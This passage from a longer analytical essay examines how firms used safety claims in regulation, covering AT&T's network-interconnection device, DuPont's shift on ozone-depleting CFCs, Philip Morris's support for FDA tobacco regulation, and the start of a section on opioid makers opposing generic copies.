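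### What the Academy panel found

The FCC had asked the Academy to judge whether the network needed protection at all. The panel took more than fifty written submissions and questioned representatives of over twenty-five organisations. The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) concluded that uncontrolled connection could do harm in four ways:

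- Hazardous voltages. Telephone workers handled wires with bare hands, close to hundreds of lines in use. Badly installed equipment that ran on mains current could put a dangerous voltage on one of them.
- Excessive signal power. Too strong a signal overloads shared components and leaks into other people's calls. Customers who sent data had a reason to exceed the limit, because a stronger signal reduced their own errors.
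- Line imbalance. Each line is a pair of wires in careful electrical balance. Poor equipment upsets the balance, which lets in noise and allows people on other lines to overhear.
- Faulty network signalling. A bad dial sends pulses that the exchange misreads, so strangers get wrong numbers and customers get wrong bills. Push-button tones were safer, since the exchange would not complete a call when a tone was out of tolerance.

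Much of this harm would fall on people other than the owner of the bad equipment. A customer whose cheap modem works well has no reason to replace it just because it causes a hiss on a neighbour's line. Some rule was therefore necessary, and the panel thought AT&T's signal limits were technically sound.

The panel accepted two ways of enforcing them. AT&T could keep supplying protective devices, or a federal agency could run a certification programme with published standards, tests by government or independent laboratories, licensed installers and regular inspections. The panel insisted that the programme include all of these parts, because good equipment could still do damage if installed badly. It would not let manufacturers certify their own products, because it wanted to keep the decision away from anyone with a direct financial interest in the equipment. AT&T also had a direct financial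 interest because it sold competing equipment, though the panel did not draw that conclusion.

In court, AT&T said the report had concluded that the protective device was, on balance, appropriate. But the panel called both protective devices and certification acceptable in its summary, and did not rank them. It also found that existing devices gave some unnecessary protection, and that some units were complicated, only marginally effective and liable to degrade performance. Since either method would protect the network, the choice had to depend on costs and economic policy, which the panel left to the FCC, and on innovation, which the panel expected certification to increase.

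### The evidence of harm and the new rules

In 1971 the FCC set up a committee, which included AT&T, to work out how PBXs might connect without the box. The committee produced a model certification programme. AT&T's chairman, John deButts, opposed certification in a September 1973 speech, saying the network was too valuable to risk "a perhaps irreversible threat to its performance" from divided responsibility.

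AT&T then told the FCC that private lines between cities drew at least 50 percent more trouble reports when a customer's own terminal was attached, and that ordinary lines drew over 25 percent more. It also cited another survey, in which 8.5 percent of customers who sent data with their own equipment were exceeding the power limits.

The trouble reports are weak evidence, as the Second Circuit recognised, because they record effects such as crosstalk without tracing the cause. A business that buys its own equipment may have a busier installation with more to go wrong. Some AT&T officials conceded that the studies didn't "prove anything". The power survey is stronger evidence, since it compares equipment with a definite limit that the Academy panel had endorsed. But it shows only that somebody needed to enforce the limit, and a certification programme would also do that.

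State regulators sided with AT&T. Using data from the company, they examined 1,523 cases of problems with customers' equipment and published their results in April 1973, according to the online History of Computer Communications. Such a count can support a ban only alongside figures for how often AT&T's own telephones failed and how many of the faults affected anyone other than the owner.

Some 1,600 independent telephone companies, as well as government agencies, had connected to AT&T's network without protective devices, and AT&T could not point to a case in which a competitor's equipment had harmed the network. AT&T replied that such harm was brief and hard to detect, and that the devices had prevented it elsewhere. Both points are reasonable, but the second can't explain the good record of those who never used the devices. This evidence is incomplete, though. The Academy panel had noted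 that most experience with direct connection came from large, skilled users, and little from smaller, less sophisticated ones.

In November 1975 the FCC ruled that AT&T's tariffs were "unnecessarily restrictive" and adopted registration rules, which became Part 68 of its regulations. The rules set technical limits for equipment. Once a manufacturer had registered a product that met them with the FCC, customers could connect it without AT&T's box. The FCC accepted AT&T's account of what might go wrong and set limits that covered the same four dangers the company had described, but it took away AT&T's power to decide who could connect.

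The FCC extended registration in steps. Its first rules left out PBXs and key systems. In 1976 it admitted those with built-in protective circuits, and the courts had disposed of the challenges by October 1977. In April 1978 it dropped the requirement for special circuits in office systems that their owners had properly registered and installed. This loosening is indirect evidence that registration worked, but a count of faults before and after would be stronger. As late as 1983 the Second Circuit wrote that nobody had proved actual harm from competitors' equipment, either to the FCC or at trial. That is what one would expect if the limits on registered equipment were working.

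### AT&T's defence and its motives

AT&T's best argument was that it was responsible for the whole service. When a call failed, the customer blamed the telephone company, which might have to trace the fault through equipment it had not chosen or installed. AT&T told the FCC in the Carterfone case that it therefore needed absolute control over the quality, installation and maintenance of every part. It added that outside suppliers would resist network improvements that made their products obsolete.

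The FCC answered that AT&T could still exclude devices that caused actual harm, and could revise its standards whenever it improved the network. Owners of outdated equipment would then have to rebuild it or stop using it. This answers the worry about progress well. It is less help to a technician trying to find a fault between two companies' equipment, but the FCC suggested later that year that customers could notify the telephone company whenever they connected a device. AT&T's responsibility for the network gave it a good claim to enforceable limits and to information, but was not enough to justify a monopoly on the connecting device.

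AT&T also explained why it chose the box in 1968. It had only a few months to replace the old tariff, and it feared that its rivals would sue under the antitrust laws if it wrote and enforced standards for their products. The Academy panel agreed that a federal agency should have authority over any certification programme. AT&T's reasons for not running a programme in 1968 were respectable, but they don't explain why deButts opposed one under federal authority five years later, when AT&T would no longer have been judging its rivals' products.

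Internal papers suggest another explanation. Early in 1968 an AT&T task force, told to build "the strongest possible case" against customers owning their equipment, advised against the device and called it a "redundant, artificial and economic barrier". A 1971 report said that telephone companies found it "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm". In 1972 an executive called the black box the "last hardware barrier" between AT&T and unlimited competition. AT&T decided in March 1973 to oppose certification, but it stayed on the FCC's committee because a "Tactics Memorandum" had concluded that leaving would speed up a decision in favour of certification.

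These documents are unusually good evidence on the test of consistency, but AT&T's opponent, Litton, chose them, and the judges had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton. AT&T said, plausibly, that people in any large company will disagree. The task force also doubted that the device would fully protect the network and wanted technical approval of all equipment instead, which makes its report look less cynical. Its members apparently believed the danger was real but thought their company's remedy was poor. Temin also describes H. I. Romnes, who became chairman in 1967, as expecting new opportunities from the Carterfone decision. Shaped belief may well describe many of the engineers, but it fits deButts less well, because he kept to his policy after subordinates had told him that certification was better.

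AT&T does badly on cost because it gave up nothing and charged its rivals' customers for the protection. The timing is ambiguous. AT&T produced the device just as it lost the ban, which looks convenient, but the FCC's ruling had forced it to file something by then. The remedy test, which compares the rule a warner wants with less restrictive rules that address the same danger, is the most revealing. AT&T's own task force presented the less restrictive rule to the company in 1968, and an independent panel called that rule acceptable in 1970, but AT&T still fought it.

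The jury found that AT&T had filed the device tariff and opposed certification in bad faith. It awarded Litton about $92 million, which was tripled under antitrust law to $277 million. Litton had entered the market in 1971 and left in early 1974. AT&T blamed Litton's failure on weak products and a bribery scandal, which may have contributed, but the appeals court upheld the award.

The case is an awkward example of regulatory capture because the FCC never prescribed the device AT&T required. The Second Circuit wrote that the decision to impose it "was made in the AT & T boardroom, not at the FCC". AT&T benefited mainly from the slow regulatory process, which took almost ten years from the Carterfone ruling to the final registration order. The court concluded that AT&T had hoped to delay the government rather than persuade it. A company can profit from a claim of danger that it expects officials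 to reject, as long as its restrictions stay in force while they consider the claim.

The danger to the network was real, but AT&T wasn't needed to guard against it, largely because of the kind of risk telephones posed. Engineers could express each of the four harms as a limit, and a laboratory could test a product against those limits before anyone connected it. If a bad telephone got through, the company could disconnect it. It is harder to replace a company's oversight with a standard when nobody knows how to write the limits or when the first failure can't be undone.

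## DuPont and the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) deplete the ozone layer, and nobody can recall them once they reach the upper atmosphere. DuPont, an American chemical company, was the largest producer. It disputed the danger for twelve years, asked for limits in 1986 and called for a complete end to production in 1988. By then it hoped to earn more from the replacements than it had from CFCs. The danger was nonetheless real, and the treaty that DuPont came to support worked. Historians still disagree about how far the prospect of profit changed the company's mind.

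### Twelve years of resistance

Manufacturers used CFCs to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, form bubbles in insulating foam and clean circuit boards. The chemicals were popular because they were nonflammable and nontoxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that these stable gases drift up to the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

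A DuPont vice president told Congress that year that the theory was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990). The claim had some basis, since nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. DuPont helped pay for research and asked legislators to wait two or three years for the results. It also promised, in newspaper advertisements and before Congress, that it was "prepared to stop production of these compounds" if reputable evidence showed a hazard to health, as quoted in Smith (1998), a study of the company's ethics. But *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, reports that in July 1975 a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the theory "a load of rubbish". If he said it, he had already rejected a theory that the advertisements treated as unsettled.

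During these years, DuPont gave its own warnings about the cost of regulation. A spokesman estimated that CFC-related industries added $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

Consumers turned against aerosols before the government did. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in March 1978, and DuPont lost a third of its CFC business. Most European governments rejected the American approach, so European producers kept their aerosol sales while DuPont and its American competitors lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. From then on, DuPont argued that any further controls should be international.

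In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the rules to other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose the change. The Reagan administration had little interest in the proposal, and in 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent.

### How a ban could pay

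In 1985 DuPont had 50 percent of the American market for CFCs and 27 percent of the world market, according to Smith. Its CFC sales of $600 million made up only 2 percent of the company's revenue. Profit after tax was only 1.6 percent of CFC sales in the late 1970s and 3 percent in the early 1980s. At 3 percent, sales of $600 million would earn $18 million a year. The patents had expired decades earlier, and the aerosol ban had left American producers with more factories than they needed.

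Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. Each substitute would require difficult chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment, which would keep most competitors out. But customers had no reason to buy substitutes while CFCs remained on sale. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFC and the substitute cost $8, a manufacturer that switched alone would spend $7 more on every refrigerator and get nothing its customers would notice. If the law made every manufacturer switch, the price of a refrigerator would rise by 1.4 percent and nobody would lose sales to a cheaper rival. Selling half as much at five times the price would give DuPont two and a half times the revenue.

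In Stigler's terms, a ban on ozone-depleting chemicals would give DuPont power over a product that competed with its substitutes, even though DuPont made that product too. DuPont came close to saying this in a position statement of September 1986. It wrote that neither the market nor regulation had "provided the needed incentives" for substitutes, and that with such incentives it could introduce them in volume in roughly five years.

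DuPont's spending on substitutes rose and fell with the prospect of regulation. The later figures come from *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005).

| Period | DuPont's spending on substitutes |
|---|---|
| Late 1970s | $3–4 million a year (Smith), or some $70 million in all (Falkner) |
| Early 1980s | Nothing (Smith) |
| Around 1986 | $5 million (Smith) |
| 1988 | More than $30 million (Falkner) |
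| 1989 | More than $45 million (Falkner) |

The two figures for the 1970s differ, since $4 million a year would come to only $24 million over six years. Smith and Falkner may have counted different things. Whichever figure is right, DuPont stopped paying for this research when the threat of regulation faded and spent heavily once a treaty existed.

### From a cap to a phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring, which no model had predicted. In June 1986 two scientists at DuPont, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, calculated what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. DuPont announced that September that it would support a worldwide limit on emissions. In its statement, the company still denied any immediate danger. It relied on models that predicted serious depletion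 if emissions grew to three to five times their level at the time, and did not mention the Antarctic ozone hole.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The treaty committed them to halve production and imports of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998 (EPA, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, 1993). On the day of the signing, a research aircraft entered the ozone hole and measured chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction that destroys ozone, at about 500 times its normal level, according to the chemists' news magazine C&EN (1988). Hoffman and Wells note in *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons* that the negotiators had also set aside early signs that ozone was thinning worldwide.

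On 22 February 1988, three senators asked DuPont to keep its promise of the 1970s. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. On 15 March, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. On 24 March, Heckert wrote to the senators again that DuPont would stop making CFCs, but he gave no date. According to a fuller Los Angeles Times report, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, the company's own analysis now showed that ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even if governments brought the treaty's cuts forward.

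McFarland was the only industry scientist on the panel. When Heckert wrote his first letter, McFarland probably knew roughly what the panel would report, though he may not have been free to tell anyone.

### Profit, evidence and the fear of regulation

Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, argue that the company backed a treaty because it expected an advantage over its competitors in substitutes. A cap gave customers reason to expect that CFCs would eventually run short, and an international cap also bound European producers. Maxwell and Briscoe also name the ozone hole and the threat of stricter American rules as causes. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, testified that nobody discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe think his testimony proves little, because the company had already turned towards substitutes in 1986.

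Edward Parson, who wrote the history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), rejects the idea that substitutes made the treaty possible. In a reply printed in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he says that chemists had known of a couple of dozen candidates since the 1970s, but that DuPont reported serious problems with all of them in 1979 and had nothing new to report in mid-1986. He says the industry supported a freeze that August because of the scientific evidence. The producers then loudly protested the 50 percent cut, and the important technical advances began only in early 1988.

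According to Parson, the story that DuPont had a secret breakthrough comes from a 1993 paper based on interviews at ICI, DuPont's British competitor. That paper appears to be an earlier one by Maxwell and Sanford Weiner. The 1997 article more cautiously describes only limited progress at DuPont and says that European producers suspected a breakthrough.

The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, answers that DuPont had identified HFC-134a, which became the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. It applied for more than twenty further patents around the time of the treaty. An anonymous lawyer quoted in *Lost in ozone again* (2011), a blog post about the dispute, recalled that the car-repair trade knew before the Senate voted that more expensive and slightly inferior substitutes existed. These facts are compatible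 with most of Parson's account. DuPont knew which chemicals might replace CFCs but did not have them ready to sell. A patented process is not yet a working factory, and in 1986 the company still had to test the chemicals for toxicity.

The timing is evidence against profit as a sufficient explanation. By 1980 CFCs were earning very little and DuPont had its patent, so a company eager to create a market for substitutes could have welcomed the EPA's proposal. DuPont instead fought it and, by Parson's account, gave up its research within about a year, before the Academy lowered its forecasts. CFC margins then improved slightly. The profit motive could plausibly explain DuPont's opposition, because the 1980 proposal covered only the United States and would have shifted more sales to the Europeans. But in that case DuPont could expect to profit only from an international agreement, and pressure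 for binding limits revived only after the discovery of the ozone hole.

DuPont's conduct in 1986 and 1987 also looks more like preparation for rules it expected than a campaign for a new market. It wanted a transition of twenty or thirty years, while the EPA wanted ten. Until 1988, the share of sales that its CFC business spent on research was less than half the company average. Smith writes that DuPont was lobbying for a stronger treaty in this period, but her evidence is a remark in Congress in July 1990 about events "not much more than about a year ago". The remark fits the position DuPont took from March 1988. Parson agrees with Maxwell and Briscoe that the company resisted deep cuts in the earlier period.

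New scientific evidence best explains the timing of DuPont's final decision. Commercial conditions can hardly have changed in the twenty days between Heckert's two letters, while the panel's report changed the science a great deal. DuPont officials understood that the report also made stricter rules much more likely. The vice president for external affairs wanted the company to announce first and get most of the credit. Falkner points out that the report did not dictate any policy, and that most industries using CFCs continued to defend the existing treaty. In his view, DuPont saw where the science was heading and moved early so that it could help design an "orderly" phase-out.

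Some accounts say that fear of lawsuits also contributed to DuPont's change of position. A producer that kept selling CFCs after scientists had linked them to skin cancer might have expected to be sued for damages, although a patient could hardly have proved which company's gas was responsible. Neither Parson's reply nor Maxwell and Briscoe's article gives liability as a reason for the change.

From 1985 the evidence, the threat of regulation and the chance of profit all pushed DuPont in the same direction, so the order of events can't show how much each mattered. DuPont's conduct after 1988 is more informative, because its interests then began to conflict with stricter protection of the ozone layer. It planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, related chemicals that do less damage to ozone but still destroy some. When environmental groups proposed banning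 many HCFCs, DuPont told Congress that the chemicals were indispensable for the time being. It had a reasonable case, since one of the HCFCs it defended had less than 2 percent of the ozone-depleting power of a common CFC, and users without a substitute might have kept their CFCs for longer. But DuPont also gave more weight to the risks of delay when they applied to the product it was abandoning, and in 1991 its executives urged the EPA to speed up the end of CFCs.

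This pattern fits beliefs shaped by self-interest at least as well as it fits a deliberate strategy. DuPont's managers accepted Steed and McFarland's 1986 conclusions, even though these were unwelcome to a CFC producer. But while waiting was cheaper, the same managers had considered scientific uncertainty a good reason to wait. The decision to stop was not much of a sacrifice either. DuPont conceded in 1992 that ending production would have "no meaningful impact on our financial results". It was still making CFCs in 1995, which it said was at the US government's request.

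### Who gained from the treaty

Large producers gained the most, while small producers, especially those in developing countries, lost because they couldn't afford to develop the new chemicals. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the alliance behind the treaty as one of "the green and the greedy", the same kind of coalition that Yandle calls Baptists and bootleggers. They recommend that environmentalists look for more allies among companies that stand to profit.

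The Protocol left DuPont's customers free to buy from someone else or to do without any similar chemical. AT&T had insisted on its own connecting device, but the treaty restricted a list of substances and left the choice of replacement open. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. According to Falkner, world consumption of the CFC they had used fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs. Greenpeace helped a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer launch a refrigerator cooled by hydrocarbons, and by 1996 the technology was used in 90 percent of the German household market. American safety rules largely kept such refrigerators out of the United States, which benefited the makers of HFC-134a.

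Congress also limited DuPont's gains. The treaty made CFCs scarce, so their price could rise well above the cost of making them, and in 1990 Congress taxed the windfall. It also restricted HCFCs over DuPont's objections. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the Protocol was not a case of capture, because nobody has shown that the industry pulled it away from the public interest. The years before 1986 are a better candidate for capture, because DuPont and its allies helped delay rules that the public turned out to need.

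Governments kept strengthening the treaty as evidence accumulated. The list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than ninety, according to Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator. The 2022 scientific assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme found that the ozone layer was recovering. It projected that, if countries keep to the treaty, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

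HFC-134a, one of the substitutes for CFCs, does not deplete ozone because it contains no chlorine, but over a century it warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The CFCs it replaced were even stronger greenhouse gases, so the switch also helped the climate, though less than a switch to hydrocarbons would have. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Protocol to cut the production and use of HFCs in stages. The UN assessment estimates that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 degrees Celsius of warming by 2100.

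## Philip Morris and the federal regulation of tobacco

In the 1990s Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, went to court to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating tobacco. It began asking for FDA regulation in 2000, just before it won the case. The danger of cigarettes was clear without the company's word, since smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. People argued about why Philip Morris wanted a regulator and who would benefit from the resulting law. Lawsuits had forced the industry to release millions of pages of internal papers, so researchers could compare what the company told the public with what it told its board.

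### From opponent to supporter

In August 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine, a drug. Philip Morris and four competitors sued, arguing that Congress had never given the agency this power. The Supreme Court agreed in March 2000. It reasoned that the FDA would have had to ban cigarettes, because the agency may allow only safe and effective devices, and that Congress plainly did not want a ban.

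By then Philip Morris was facing heavy legal and financial losses elsewhere. In 1994 tobacco executives had sworn before Congress that nicotine was not addictive. The industry had a legal reason to deny addiction. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes a memo from the industry's lobby, the Tobacco Institute, that called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", because a company cannot easily argue that an addict smokes by free choice. In 1998 the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion. Philip Morris also lost $83 billion in stock value in 1998 and 1999, according to *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009). The company started to admit that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, and in February 2000, three weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, it said that it was open to "some" regulation.

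In 2001 Philip Morris favoured two Republican bills, both of which failed. In 2004 it joined the main health charities in backing a stronger bill, which passed the Senate but not the House. In June 2009 Congress passed a later version, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which the other big cigarette companies opposed.

### What the internal documents show

The main study of the company's motives is McDaniel and Malone's *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005). They searched a public archive of the company's papers for documents dated between October 1998, when the company began to discuss a new policy, and December 2004. They started with terms such as "FDA" and "regulatory strategy", then added names and phrases from the results. They found over 18,000 documents, about 3,000 of them relevant.

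Philip Morris said publicly that regulation would make its business more predictable. It then ran twelve focus groups to find out which explanations for its support people would believe. Participants found business reasons more plausible than moral ones. After a national poll gave similar results, the company settled on its core messages in an internal memo: "stability, predictability and uniformity," along with the need to ensure that only informed adults smoked.

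In March 2001 Steve Parrish, the senior vice president for corporate affairs, gave the board a different emphasis. He told the directors that regulation was part of a larger plan to make Philip Morris a normal, legitimate corporation and end its isolation. The company had reason to think this would work, because in its own poll 50 percent of adults had an unfavourable image of Philip Morris, but only 35 percent did once they knew that it supported FDA regulation. Philip Morris also knew from the same research that FDA regulation might mislead its customers about the product, since 63 percent thought it would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe.

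Philip Morris's other large concern was lawsuits. A 1965 law barred states from requiring their own warning labels, and courts had read it as blocking some claims for damages. When a Senate draft proposed to repeal that protection, the company's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told Senate staff that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill the bill. The company's public white paper on regulation did not mention this condition. In *Compromise or Capitulation*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) cite a 1998 legal paper in which the company proposed that the government keep consumers informed of the risks of smoking. They think Philip Morris hoped to pass part of its liability to the government along with that duty.

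Predictability may still have been a real reason. A company can test a true explanation before using it. Parrish also told the board that some regulation was inevitable and that a Republican Congress would probably write a milder law than a later Democratic one. The company's interest in its reputation was not entirely secret. In 2004 a company lawyer, Mark Berlind, told Convenience Store News, in *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, that supporting the bill would "solidify" Philip Morris's standing as the most responsible cigarette maker. Someone reading only the company's press statements could have learned of that interest, but not that the company had chosen among its reasons by testing which ones the public would accept, or that it would kill a bill over one condition.

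The documents also show that Philip Morris made a misleading public statement about the House bill. In June 2001 Parrish told the Washington Post that the company had "significant problems" with the bill and did not back it. Yet the company's public relations firm, in consultation with it, appears to have prepared talking points, a letter seeking co-sponsors and a newspaper article for the bill's sponsor. When Berlind admitted to a trade journal that the company preferred the two Republican bills, an executive at the firm wrote to him, "I would still not concede the obvious". Philip Morris does badly here on the test of consistency, because its public statements did not match its internal documents and lobbying.

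A Philip Morris lawyer told a congressman that it was "actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because nobody would then think the effort "pro-tobacco". Competitors' opposition can therefore help the company they are criticizing, even when it is sincere.

McDaniel and Malone's funders included an anti-smoking foundation, but anyone can check their selection of documents against the archive, which was not true of the papers that Litton chose for its case against AT&T. The larger weakness is that the archive held only 115 Philip Morris documents from 2003 and none from 2004, so its documents do not show why the company accepted a much stronger bill in 2004. The study also reports no document in which Philip Morris sought regulation to freeze market shares. Competitors and financial analysts made that charge, and it has to rest on the contents of the law.

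### The "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, had about half the American cigarette market. Analysts told Reuters that the company could absorb the cost of regulation more easily than smaller companies (*Cigarette makers split as tobacco wars resume*, 2007). R.J. Reynolds, which makes Camel, called the 2004 version of the bill the most anti-competitive that Congress had passed in decades. Some opponents called the 2007 version the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

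Barker treats the legislation as capture and compares it with the railways' support for federal regulation in the 1880s. He observes that the railways were nearly unanimous while the tobacco companies were split, which makes it more plausible that the tobacco legislation gave some companies an advantage over their rivals. Three provisions attracted most of the suspicion.

The Act revived the FDA's 1996 rule, which banned brand sponsorship of sporting events and limited advertisements in magazines with many young readers to black text on white. A smaller brand needs advertising to win smokers away from a famous one. A Morningstar analyst said Reynolds's managers did not want "the clock to stop" while Camel had 10 percent of the market.

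Barker doubts that the gain would have been large. The 1998 settlement had already closed off most advertising, and the Supreme Court had struck down a Massachusetts limit for violating free speech. Less advertising would probably also shrink the whole market. If total sales fell by 10 percent, Philip Morris would need to raise its share from 50 to about 56 percent to sell as many cigarettes as before, though it would save some money on advertisements. Advertising limits have suited the whole industry before. Glantz and colleagues describe how cigarette companies cooperated in taking their advertisements off television and radio in 1970. Broadcasters then no longer had to carry free anti-smoking messages in reply, which had been affecting smokers more than the advertisements had.

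The U.S. Code, in *Application for review of certain tobacco products*, defines a tobacco product as "new" if it was not on the American market on 15 February 2007 or if its maker modified it after that date. A new product needs FDA approval, for which its maker must show that selling it is appropriate for the protection of public health. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) said it was hard to imagine how an ordinary cigarette could meet that standard, but Marlboro did not have to meet it because it was already on the market.

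But the barrier was incomplete. A company could sell a product that was "substantially equivalent" to an old one, or a minor modification of it. For 21 months, it could also begin selling while its claim of equivalence was pending. A newcomer could therefore copy an existing cigarette, but would struggle to offer anything different. The cut-off date seems to have an innocent explanation. Senators introduced *S. 625* (2007), an earlier version of the Act, that day, and using it as the cut-off would stop companies from rushing out new products while Congress debated.

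The Act banned fruit, sweet and other flavours in cigarettes but exempted menthol. Menthol cigarettes made up more than a quarter of a market worth about $70 billion, and more than three quarters of African American smokers used them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the exemption was widely seen as a concession to win Philip Morris's support. Seven former health secretaries asked Congress to remove the exemption.

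The bill's exemption for menthol is good evidence of the industry's influence but poor evidence that Philip Morris was attacking its rivals. The best-selling menthol brand was Newport, made by Lorillard, which opposed the bill. A menthol ban would have hurt Lorillard more than Philip Morris, so Philip Morris should have wanted one if its only aim was to raise its rivals' costs.

### Why the health groups accepted the bargain

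Matthew Myers led the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the most prominent of the health groups behind the bill. In *FDA legislation* (2007), he argued that these groups should judge the bill by whether it would save lives, whatever Philip Morris thought of it. He counted 63 national health organisations in favour. He also noted that every other tobacco company opposed the bill, which suggested that most of the industry expected to lose by it.

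Myers was not naive about his ally. In 2003 he had blamed the collapse of negotiations on loopholes that the industry wanted, and in *Philip Morris Breaks Promise Not to Fight Smoke-Free Laws* (2007) he accused the company of leading the fight against such laws in Texas and Virginia. His main claim was that Philip Morris had moved towards the health groups. A comparison of what the company wanted in 2001 with what Congress passed largely supports him:

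| What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What the 2009 Act did |
|---|---|
| Text-only warnings on 25% of the pack | Required large graphic warnings on the front and back |
| To keep the words "light" and "ultra light" | Banned them |
| No changes that would make cigarettes unappealing | Set no such limit on the FDA |
| No power to eliminate nicotine | Let the FDA reduce nicotine, but not to zero |
| Approval of reduced-risk products based on benefits to individual smokers | Required a benefit to the whole population as well |
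| To keep federal limits on state rules and lawsuits | Let states restrict advertising, but not set product standards |

Philip Morris kept its protection against the removal of all nicotine but compromised on most of its other demands. McDaniel and Malone suspected that it endorsed a strong bill in 2004 because it knew the bill would fail. That may be right, but it can't explain the company's support in 2009, when Democrats controlled Congress and the White House and the bill was likely to pass. By then, the company may have decided that reputation and stability were worth accepting stricter rules. It may also have expected the FDA to have trouble using its new powers.

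Glantz and colleagues feared the second possibility. The FDA had to consider whether a change to cigarettes was technically achievable and whether it would create demand for contraband before requiring it, and Glantz and colleagues thought these conditions would invite years of lawsuits. They also objected to giving the tobacco industry non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee, since a federal court had found in 2006 that the companies had broken racketeering law. They thought even a perfect law would benefit the market leader, because regulation tends to preserve existing positions, so they didn't base their case on Philip Morris's gain.

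They disagreed with Myers mostly about what Congress would have passed instead. Myers compared the bill with no federal regulation, and with a 1998 bill that the whole public-health movement had supported and that he considered weaker. Glantz and colleagues compared it with what a new president and Congress might have passed in 2009 if the health groups had reopened a bargain struck under Republican rule. If they were right, the Act fits what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which a rule helps the public less than it should. Nobody tested whether a stronger bill had the votes to pass.

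### After 2009

Philip Morris did not gain the predicted monopoly. It still had about half the cigarette market a decade after the Act, and slightly less than half by the early 2020s. This steady share is consistent with the critics' main prediction, that the law would preserve the company's lead. But the share was also about half in 2007, before the Act, and might have stayed there without it. Reynolds strengthened its own position by buying Lorillard in 2015.

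The cut-off date mattered most for e-cigarettes, which had hardly featured in the debate. Nearly all of them had reached the American market after February 2007, so when the FDA extended the Act to them in 2016, their makers had to apply for permission. Cigarettes already on sale in 2007 were exempt, though they were almost certainly more harmful. This protected every established cigarette maker, including those that had fought the law.

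Supporters of the bill expected it to reduce smoking, and the House added provisions to replace the excise tax revenue that would be lost as tobacco sales declined. Surveys put smoking among American adults at about 21 percent in 2009 and about 12 percent in 2022. Much of that decline probably had other causes, since smoking was already falling before the Act, and higher taxes, indoor smoking bans and e-cigarettes also contributed. Michael Siegel, a public-health professor who opposed the bill, complained that its supporters never estimated how many lives it would save. Without such an estimate, there is no forecast to compare with the result.

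The FDA was slow to use its strongest powers, as Glantz and colleagues had feared. A federal appeals court threw out the agency's first graphic warnings in 2012, after other tobacco companies sued. The FDA did not propose a ban on menthol cigarettes until 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. The FDA first proposed a limit on nicotine in cigarettes that same month, more than fifteen years after Congress had given it the power to set one.

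## Safety claims against generic Suboxone and OxyContin

The FDA also decides when cheaper copies of a medicine can be sold. In 2012 two makers of opioid drugs asked it to block copies of their own older pills, arguing that the older pills were unsafe. In February 2013 the agency rejected the claim about Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction. Less than eight weeks later it accepted the claim about OxyContin, a painkiller. Both companies stood to profit, so that can't explain why the FDA treated their claims differently.

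### How withdrawing a drug can block its copies

A company that wants to sell a new drug must show in clinical trials that the drug is safe and effective. Since 1984, makers of generic copies have been able to skip most of that work. A generic maker names the original as its reference and shows that its version has the same active ingredient, strength and form, and acts the same way in the body. The FDA then relies on its earlier finding that the original is safe and effective.

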